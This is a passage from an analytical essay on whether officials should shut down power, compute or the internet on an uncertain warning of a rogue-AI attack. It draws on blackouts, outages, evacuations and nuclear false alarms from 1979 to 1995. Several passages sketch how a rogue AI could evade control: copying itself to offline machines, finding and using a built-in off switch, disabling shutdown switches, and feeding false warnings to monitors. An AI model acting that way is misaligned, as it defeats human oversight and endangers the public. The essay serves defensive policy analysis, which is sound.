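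The institute also points out that PG&E may be liable for a fire but loses only some electricity sales in a shutoff, while its customers bear the rest of the cost. Shutoffs therefore protect the company at little expense, even when they cost California more than they save. An official who would be blamed for a missed attack, but whose department would not pay for lost wages and spoiled food, would have a similar reason to act too readily.

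Cost estimates for these shutoffs are very uncertain. KQED's *Economic Cost of Power Shutoffs Could Run Into Billions of Dollars* reports expert estimates from $65 million to $2.5 billion for one week in late October 2019. The estimates depend heavily on what they include. The Manhattan Institute used the economic value of electricity to Californians, while CaixaBank counted lost spending. People would pay a good deal to keep a fridge, a lift or a dialysis machine running, but spending figures leave out most of that value.

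PG&E has since found a much narrower tool, "fast-trip" settings, which make protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days so that a line switches off almost instantly when, for example, a branch touches it. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compared lines with and without these settings that faced similar fire risk. The settings cut the chance of a line starting a fire by 82 percent on high-risk days, and did so more cheaply than burying lines or clearing trees. Turning off the power in advance should prevent nearly all such fires, but everyone on the line loses power whether or not a branch falls.

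Defenders against an AI attack would like something similar, such as a switch that isolates one building when its behaviour changes. Engineers know how to recognise the surge of current that a branch on a power line produces, but nobody knows what the equivalent signal would be for an unforeseen attack.

### Restarting a dead grid

Power stations usually need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total collapse, engineers have to begin with the few "black-start" stations that can start without it. Many of these are hydroelectric, since letting water into a turbine takes little power. Each one supplies a small island of lines and customers. Engineers then add customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand equal at every step, because an overloaded island collapses again. Each block draws more power than usual, because fridges and heaters that have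 been off for hours all switch on together. Before joining two islands, engineers must synchronise their alternating currents.

The Iberian grid took about half a minute to go from the first loss of generation to total collapse, and most of a day to restart. According to the timeline in ENTSO-E (2025), from the association of European grid operators, operators re-energised a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and a link from Morocco 20 minutes later. Spanish hydroelectric stations began their black starts within the first hour. Portugal's two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, around four and five hours after the collapse. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again just after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 percent of demand.

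heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls the fast recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size, although some areas waited up to 16 hours for power and grid companies had trouble communicating with one another. France could send power because, as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes, the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance. If governments shut down the whole continent at once, every country would have to restart from its own black-start stations.

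A planned cut could be easier to reverse than a collapse. Operators could keep some stations running at low output and maintain power in isolated sections of the grid around hospitals and waterworks. If they disconnected only the lines to a data centre, the rest of the grid would not need a black start (a restart from total shutdown). But these advantages depend on preparation and working communications. If a government shut down the communications networks along with the power, engineers would find it harder to coordinate the restart, and an attacker still inside the control systems could sabotage the restart.

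### Stopping computers and networks

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, or less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could monitor, but they did not measure harm to patients.

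CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, and restoring 97 percent of the affected systems took about six days. A compute shutdown could cause the same problem if it left machines unusable, but it would probably be much easier to reverse if it saved their data and suspended them cleanly.

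Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 shows that even intact machines may not restart smoothly. An automated system deleted the network address of a database in northern Virginia, and thousands of apps and websites that relied on it failed. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and they had to limit new requests while they cleared the backlog. Full recovery took nearly 15 hours. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

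Governments usually order national internet shutdowns to control protest. But in June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut off nearly all of its international connections and said it was blocking cyberattacks. Iranians lost access to news and outside warnings while bombs were falling. In September 2025, the Taliban shut down Afghanistan's internet for about 48 hours. Most phone services failed too, because they used the same cables. Flights stopped, and UN staff helping earthquake survivors had to rely on radio and a few satellite links.

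The usual cost estimates for such shutdowns are old. In 2016, the accounting firm Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, that would be about $800 million, or roughly 1 percent of daily output. The loss would probably be higher now that shops, hospitals and payroll departments depend on remote servers. During the Iberian blackout, CaixaBank found that online spending fell even in parts of Spain that still had power, probably because servers on the mainland were down.

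A compute shutdown is likely to do more damage each year as dependence on AI grows. At first a company uses AI to help staff who could do the job without it, so a shutdown only slows them down. Later the company hires fewer people, those who remain get out of practice, and nobody maintains the procedure for working without AI. A shutdown then stops the work. Switching to another supplier won't help if the order covers every leading model, or if thousands of other companies are trying to switch at once. Emergency services may also be using AI to decide where to send ambulances.

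Suppose the cost of the $20 billion shutdown rose by 50 percent a year. After five years it would be about $152 billion, and the threshold for acting would have risen from 0.4 percent to about 3 percent if nothing else changed. The threshold might rise more slowly than this, because an attack would probably also do more damage once society had connected more of its machinery to AI. Governments can hold down the cost of a shutdown by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to practise working without AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

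### Sheltering and evacuation

When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, about 2.5 million people left the Houston area and the coast, many in extreme heat and traffic that hardly moved. More than 100 died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. The storm then turned east and largely spared Houston. The US National Hurricane Center attributes seven deaths to the storm's direct effects. That number is low partly because the coast had been evacuated, but most of the people who left Houston would have been safer at home.

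The evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 did far more harm for each person moved. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised over 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", from causes including exhaustion, interrupted medical care and the strain of displacement. Local panels decide each case and families receive compensation, so the total is not an excess-death estimate like those for the blackouts. It also includes some people who had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that residents of five evacuated nursing homes died at 2.7 times the pre-evacuation rate. The rate hardly changed at some homes, so better transport and care might have prevented many of the deaths.

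A British team led by Waddington concluded in 2017 that the radiation risk could not justify relocating anyone from around Fukushima. But the officials who ordered the evacuation did not know how much radiation the reactors would release, so leaving for a few days may have been a reasonable precaution. Officials had much better information when they later decided to keep people away for years. After an AI alarm, the order to leave might likewise be defensible, and a slow return might do most of the harm.

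Staying at home avoids the dangers of the road, but the effects of a sheltering order are hard to measure, as the pandemic lockdowns of 2020 show. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that government measures, especially lockdowns, had averted about 3 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. In 2022, Herby, Jonung and Hanke combined the results of many studies and concluded that lockdowns in spring 2020 had reduced COVID deaths by only 0.2 percent on average.

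Much of the gap comes from different comparisons. Flaxman and colleagues compared the actual epidemic with one in which people carried on as normal. Herby and colleagues compared places with stricter and looser rules, and frightened people stayed at home in both. Critics of the 0.2 percent figure objected that a single study dominated the average. We can infer little from either number about an AI attack, in which sheltering might be useless or might save nearly everyone, depending on the weapon.

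Economists disagree in a similar way about the cost. Britain's output in April 2020 was about 25 percent below its February level, a loss of roughly £1.5 billion a day or £22 a person. The order to stay at home may have caused only a small part of that. Goolsbee and Syverson used phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. If the same share applied to Britain, the order cost about £3 a person per day. But people stayed at home voluntarily because they could see the virus was killing people. Without a visible attack, the order would be the main reason for staying in, and the government would be responsible for most of the loss.

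Lost learning was among the harms that outlasted the lockdowns. Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries and found in 2023 that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a normal school year's learning and had not yet made it up. A few days of sheltering would not cause a comparable loss.

### Three options with global reach

Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered an internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system.

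A nuclear weapon could be exploded high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse, with the aim of destroying the computers that an AI runs on, or at least its electricity supply. The first part of the pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength it would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic parts. A slower part can damage power lines and transformers.

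Vermeer estimates that the electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would exceed 75 percent of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside by a factor of ten, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might therefore wreck the public's power supply and leave many of the attacker's computers working. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. It is also the hardest of the three to reverse, because calling it off would not repair burnt-out transformers.

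Vermeer describes a third way to shut down the internet, in addition to the address-system and cable shutdowns covered earlier. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest "Tier 1" networks all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. A smaller, accidental version of this happened in 2020, when one large network blocked new routes and did not remove old ones when neighbouring networks requested it. But most Tier 1 networks are probably outside the United States, other networks' monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI might set up its own routes.

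Shutting down the internet would also disrupt industrial controls, finance, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces. Vermeer points out that people would then have to find and remove every copy of the AI without using the internet to coordinate. A shutdown could hurt the defenders more than the attacker, especially if the AI had already copied itself to machines that could keep running offline.

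One type of AI tool, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain speculative. They would consume computing power or break into systems on a huge scale, and might be difficult to remove afterwards. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The restrictions that keep a hunter/killer under human control could make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

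The main advantage of AI tools built to fight a rogue AI would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. The tools would lose that advantage if the government had already ordered a compute shutdown. Vermeer suggests using the tools first, then limiting the internet to stop any surviving copies of the rogue AI from spreading, with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. He doubts that any of the three would be reliable. He favours preventing the crisis, and agreeing in advance on local and national measures that many countries could carry out together.

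### Why a small cut may be affordable and a global one not

The cases above give a rough range for each action. The per-person figures come from simple division, and the evacuation cost is Marzocchi and Woo's estimate for Vesuvius spread over three months.

| Action | Money lost per person | Excess deaths per million people | Time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid cut | €9–36 in total (Spain 2025); $80–200 (2003); $420–840 (California 2019) | About 4 (Spain) to 11 (New York City) | Hours to four days, longer for some factories |
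| Internet shutdown | About $2.40 a day in 2016, probably much more now | No good estimate | Hours to days |
| Mass sheltering | £3–22 a day | Disputed | Days, but years for lost schooling |
| Evacuation | About €90 a day | About 40 (Rita) to over 10,000 (Fukushima) | Days to years |

Longer cuts do more harm per day, because people use up their reserves. Phones go flat within a day or so, then food spoils, and later hospitals run short of generator fuel. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, some residents had no power for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first five months or so, or about 900 per million people. That rate is about 80 times New York's in the 2003 blackout, but the storm also wrecked roads and homes, so the loss of power accounts for only part of the toll.

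Wider power cuts also do more harm per person. When one town loses power, ambulances can take its patients to the next town and repair crews can come from elsewhere. A national cut leaves much less outside help available, and a global one leaves none.

Suppose governments cut power worldwide for a day, halving the world's output and killing people at the rates seen in Spain and New York. The lost output would be about $160 billion, and 30,000 to 90,000 people would die, adding $300 billion to $900 billion at $10 million a life. In the earlier example, where acting averts half of a $10 trillion loss, the threshold would rise from 0.4 percent to roughly 10 to 20 percent. A month-long cut would cost about $5 trillion in output alone, as much as it averted. With deaths included, it would not be justified even if an attack were certain, unless the attack threatened far more than $10 trillion.

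If cutting off only one data centre cost $50 million and averted 1 percent of the same loss, the threshold would be 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. Acting on such warnings could be worthwhile even if most of them proved false.

A short, local cut may also achieve very little. A data centre's backup generators might outlast it, in which case the cut would harm the region without stopping the AI. Even if the computers stop, the AI's files remain on their disks, and it can run again when the power returns. A brief cut is worth the harm it does mainly when defenders know which machines to search and can wipe them before service resumes. They are most likely to manage this soon after an escape, before the AI has spread, but that is also when officials have the least evidence that an attack is under way.

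## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles face a similar shortage of evidence, and may have only minutes to decide whether an attack has begun. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. Four of them, two in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one in Russia, are documented well enough to show what went wrong and how people caught the mistake. These cases are probably the best evidence of how people handle an alarm when both acting on a false one and ignoring a real one could be disastrous, although a nuclear launch differs from an AI shutdown in important ways.

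### How an alarm climbed the American system

In 1979, the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the infrared glow of burning rocket motors, and ground radars, which tracked the missiles themselves. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from some of the sensors.

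When anything looked like a threat, the command posts held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order precautions such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. A missile attack conference added the president. According to a White House table from 1977, an alarm would go straight from the second level to the third if NORAD rated the threat medium or high.

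| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

These are the senators' counts. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds a third threat assessment conference in 1980, on 6 June. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the disarmament researcher Pavel Podvig also thinks GAO was wrong.

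The senators counted one threat assessment conference for every 37 display conferences about a possible threat. Most of the routine conferences began with a real infrared signal, because other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor. Less sensitive satellites might have missed a launch, so the Air Force accepted thousands of minor alarms and relied on people to sort them out.

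On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up a falling piece of an old rocket. Odom (1979), military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer had considered a wider call that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom had found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He could have put the president on the line instantly, but the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

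In March 1980, a Soviet submarine crew in training launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, prompting a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected the launch correctly, so the only question was what it meant.

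### Training data on a live screen, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same warning went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. It came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system, and it looked realistic because the scenario was written to imitate a Soviet attack.

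How it got there remains unclear. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Missiles from submarines near the coast could have landed within minutes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, which is included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, staff there and at SAC had noticed things that did not fit a real attack, and the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to make its own assessment, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The satellites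 and radars exposed the error, because they were working normally and none of them had detected a missile.

By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear forces and that the episode was generally reassuring. But in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had read that no senior official had known about it, and feared that the world could come to the brink of war without the president's knowledge.

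### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Over the next quarter of an hour, the numbers changed several times and differed between command posts. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed.

The false alarm came from a safety check in which NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that its lines to them were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The fault was in the equipment that sent the messages, so NORAD's own screens stayed clear and its staff could not see what the others were receiving.

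About two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers caught on the ground would be destroyed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that SAC takes this step even when it knows the data are ambiguous. Staff at every command post decided within minutes that the warning was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

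Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference 14 minutes in and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later, although by then everyone on the call thought the data were wrong. The senators say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and can see no good reason for either conference. The second one led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

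To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration and waited for the error to recur. It recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software check installed after the first alarm did not block the second. This time the display conference ended after four minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes.

Engineers then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave NORAD a screen that showed its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. It is a little worrying that nobody had made these cheap, sensible changes earlier.

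A well-known story from Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, may belong to this incident. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then phoned back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated the calls to November 1979, but that alarm came mid-morning, and Podvig connects the story with 3 June. If Gates had the substance right, an alarm came closer to the president than the conference counts suggest, because Odom's calls bypassed the official sequence.

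### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union ringed its territory with radars, but a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. This gave leaders at most 15 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States. The Oko satellites, which the Soviet Union had added to its warning system only that year, were meant to extend the warning to about 30 minutes by detecting launches. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes nine satellites in long, narrow orbits that took turns monitoring the American missile fields.

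On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. NATO was preparing to put new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that an exercise planned for later that autumn would be cover for an invasion.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had to tell the main warning centre whether the satellites' alarm was valid. The General Staff may have received the alarm automatically, because Petrov later recalled that they were calling him for more information.

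Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight. The designers had the satellites view the missile fields at a very shallow angle, across the edge of the Earth, through a great deal of air that absorbed most of the sunlight reflected by the ground and clouds. But near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. At the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the Sun. High clouds above Malmstrom could have reflected sunlight to the satellite, with much less air above them to weaken the glare. As the angle changed, one cloud after another would have lit up, which would explain why the launches seemed to come one at a time.

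The paper itself calls this hypothesis a guess. The alignment is hard to dismiss as a coincidence, but the paper doesn't establish that there were clouds in the right place. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit for a second view of the same fields. That fits the sunlight explanation, though a second view would have been useful whatever caused the alarm.

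Petrov gave several reasons for deciding that the warning was false. He expected an American attack to begin with a huge barrage, but the warning showed only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Finally, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at first. If satellites gave 30 minutes of warning and radars 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack, and Petrov had to give an answer before that time was up. The small number of missiles reported suggested a false alarm from the start, but only on the assumption that the United States would open with a large strike. A few missiles might have come first to kill the leadership or disable communications, with the main attack to follow. Petrov later described his decision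 as a 50-50 guess at best.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. He could only report the alarm as real or false, and there were at least three levels of command above him: the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff, which would have taken any decision together with political leaders. Telling them that the computer was wrong still took courage. The designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, and Petrov believed investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat for the system's flaws.

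Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. According to an analysis by Chatham House, a British policy institute, the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation because both sides deeply mistrusted each other and kept forces near hair-trigger alert. Podvig doubts that a launch was close. He argues that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not plan to launch on warning, but expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with its surviving missiles and submarines. In his account, a satellite warning might at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command preparing the forces to retaliate, and they would not have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Podvig also thinks somebody higher up would have recognised the alarm as false.

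Podvig's account is more convincing because it draws on how the Soviet command system worked, while the alarming version tends to rest on the assumption that it worked like the American one. His account does not quite settle the matter, because frightened leaders might not have followed their own plans, and a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch. Petrov was probably not the last person who could have stopped a war, but he stopped the alarm at the level where it was easiest to stop.

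### A research rocket, January 1995

Before dawn on 25 January 1995, a Russian radar picked up a rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, writes that it resembled a Trident, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines. The rocket's path suggested that the United States might be about to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere.

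The object was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage scientific rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. They had notified dozens of countries, including Russia, but the message never reached the radar crews, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile*. A real missile launched from northern Norway could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. The radar operators reported an unidentified missile to a general on duty, who sent the alert to the highest levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that the general may have feared that even a single missile could disable Russia's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Within minutes, the rocket's course showed that it was not a threat, because it was heading away from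 Russia toward the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

FAS says that the alert activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could have authorised a nuclear strike, and Wright says that Russia prepared to attack the United States. Russian specialists consider the incident much less serious. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates its seriousness "three out of 10" and suggests that somebody may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. The nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger at all. An officer quoted in a 1997 *Izvestia* article, summarised by Russia Matters, said that the rocket's course required no extraordinary action.

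PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so it is hard to say who is right. Russian officers had reason to play the incident down, and Yeltsin had reason to play it up when Western countries were talking about the weakness of his armed forces. But the general's worry, if FAS has it right, is a useful check on Petrov's reasoning, because it means a Russian officer thought a single missile might be enough to start a war, eleven years after Petrov decided that five were too few.

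### Whether the safeguards worked

American officials saw the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence that the safeguards worked, because people had caught the errors. Brown told Carter after the first alarm that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

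The political scientist Scott Sagan drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that in a system with many closely connected parts, some failures will combine in ways nobody planned for, and that adding safeguards adds more parts that can fail. In one of his examples, an extra radar caused a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Air Force had hurriedly turned additional radars towards Cuba. Operators at one of them, in New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. NORAD learned the report was false only when no explosion followed.

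Both American cases fit this pattern. Software testing produced the attack data of November 1979, and a feature designed to check the lines produced the false numbers of June 1980. NORAD's search for the fault then set off another alert. Sagan later listed other ways backups can fall short: they may all share one fault, people may take less care because somebody else is checking, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks.

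According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan also thought that officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the chip failure, or if US-Soviet relations had been in crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Kuril launches had caused a threat assessment conference less than three months before. He accused officials of blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid asking whether they had designed the system badly. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

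The officials' best reply is that no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. This is evidence in their favor, but it isn't strong, because there were so few of the most serious alarms. If officers wrongly escalated one in every 20 threat assessment conferences to a missile attack conference, they would still have an 81 percent chance of getting through four without a mistake. The thousands of routine conferences add little, because dismissing weak alarms doesn't show that officers can dismiss convincing ones. The record is also biased, because if a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be few people left to examine it.

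In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the probability of a nuclear war in which the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. Their model starts with the rate of false alarms and estimates how likely each one is to progress through the later stages to a decision to launch. If a false alarm could start a war in calm periods as well as in crises, they put the probability at roughly 0.02 to 7 percent a year, or from once in 5,000 years to once in 14.

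The range is so wide because no alarm has gone through the final stages, and nobody can measure how a president would respond. The peaceful record makes the top of the range look unlikely, since at 7 percent a year the chance of 40 years without such a war is only about 5 percent. At 1 percent a year the chance is 67 percent, so the history that reassured officials could have occurred even with a risk that most people would find intolerable.

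Sagan's argument shows that safeguards can cause false alarms, but in all four cases people also needed some of those safeguards to discover that the alarm was false. The satellites and radars that NORAD checked in 1979 were the kind of duplication he distrusted. A more useful test of a new check is whether it can produce an alarm by itself or can only confirm one. The line-check messages, for example, could put 200 missiles on a screen but did nothing to show whether any were coming.

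### A mistaken launch and a mistaken shutdown

The case for waiting is much weaker for a power shutdown than for a nuclear launch, for the reason alone that a government can turn the power back on but cannot recall a missile. Some people will still die before power returns, as happened in Spain and New York.

Under the cost-loss rule, the case for launching on a warning is far weaker than the case for the $20 billion shutdown in the earlier example. A mistaken launch would probably start a nuclear war, so its cost, C, is about as large as L, the loss from an attack. Launching also does little to protect the country that launches, because the enemy's missiles are already in the air. If it averted 20 percent of the loss by destroying weapons that the enemy had held back, the threshold would be 1 divided by 0.2, or 500 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the shutdown. Since no probability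 can exceed 100 percent, no warning would justify launching on those grounds. The formula leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason governments threaten to retaliate.

So the same evidence can justify opposite decisions. Petrov's guess was about 50-50. An official who gave an AI attack those odds should order the $20 billion shutdown at once, unless waiting for a quick check would lose very little. On the assumptions used earlier, those odds would justify even a one-day worldwide power cut, which has a threshold of roughly 10 to 20 percent.

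Waiting also had an advantage in the nuclear cases that it may not have against an AI. A missile has a predicted time of impact, and when that time passes with no explosion, the alarm is over. This is partly how the duty officer dealt with the radar warning of October 1979. An AI attack might have no such deadline, so an hour with no visible activity could mean either that there was no attack or that the system was still copying itself.

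The Soviet Union could also wait because it expected enough of its weapons to survive a first strike. The equivalent for AI would be a means of shutdown that still works after an attack has begun. If a rogue system could disable the switches or move to machines beyond their reach, officials who waited might lose the ability to act. A system that doubled the number of machines it controlled every 20 minutes would have tripled it in the 33 minutes of the June 1980 alert. A slower system would leave more time, but officials might not know how fast it was spreading.

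None of the false signals in the four cases came from an enemy, and causes such as sunlight and faulty chips do not adapt when somebody checks them. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers who coped so well with bad data could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed false data into the system. An AI that had broken into the monitoring equipment might do this by sending absurd warnings until staff began to ignore them, or by making a real attack look as disorderly as the numbers of June 1980.

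SAC's engine starts offer a more encouraging comparison. The crews prepared to leave as soon as the warning arrived, before anyone had established that it was real, and switched off their engines a few minutes later. Isolating a suspicious data centre could work the same way. But an opponent may react to a precaution it sees. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, and a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Similarly, an AI that noticed the first data centre going offline might bring its plans forward.

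Podvig is gloomier about June 1980 and concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. SAC's officers could see from the direct sensor data that no submarine had launched anything, but they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists were written for an attack that could come at any minute and had no entry for a machine behaving strangely for unknown reasons. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there understood how the AI had reached its conclusion. A centre that used AI monitors to watch for a rogue AI would have the same problem.

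### What Petrov's example supports

Petrov, whom people often cite as proof that a person should be free to disbelieve a machine, is famous because the alarm he dismissed was false. Other officers have been wrong to dismiss a warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California, so he told the operators not to worry. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began less than an hour later. The lieutenant's explanation was as reasonable as Petrov's, and he too was using a new warning system that few people trusted.

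A false alarm from the lieutenant would only have woken some sailors and pilots on a Sunday, whereas Petrov's superiors might have taken a step towards nuclear war if he had reported an attack. This difference is the strongest reason to treat Petrov's example only as support for doubt before an irreversible act. The example would apply to Vermeer's nuclear explosions in space, less strongly to a long power cut across a continent, and hardly at all to disconnecting one building for an hour.

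Besides hesitating before something irreversible, Petrov noticed that the evidence fitted a malfunction better than an attack. That habit is valuable whatever the proposed action, and an analyst with good reason to think a sensor is broken should report it even if the response would do little harm. But Petrov's best argument required a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. Soviet officers had studied American forces for decades and could say that five missiles were too few. Nobody knows how many compromised servers would be too few for an AI attack, which might begin with just a handful of odd events.

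## What evidence should suffice

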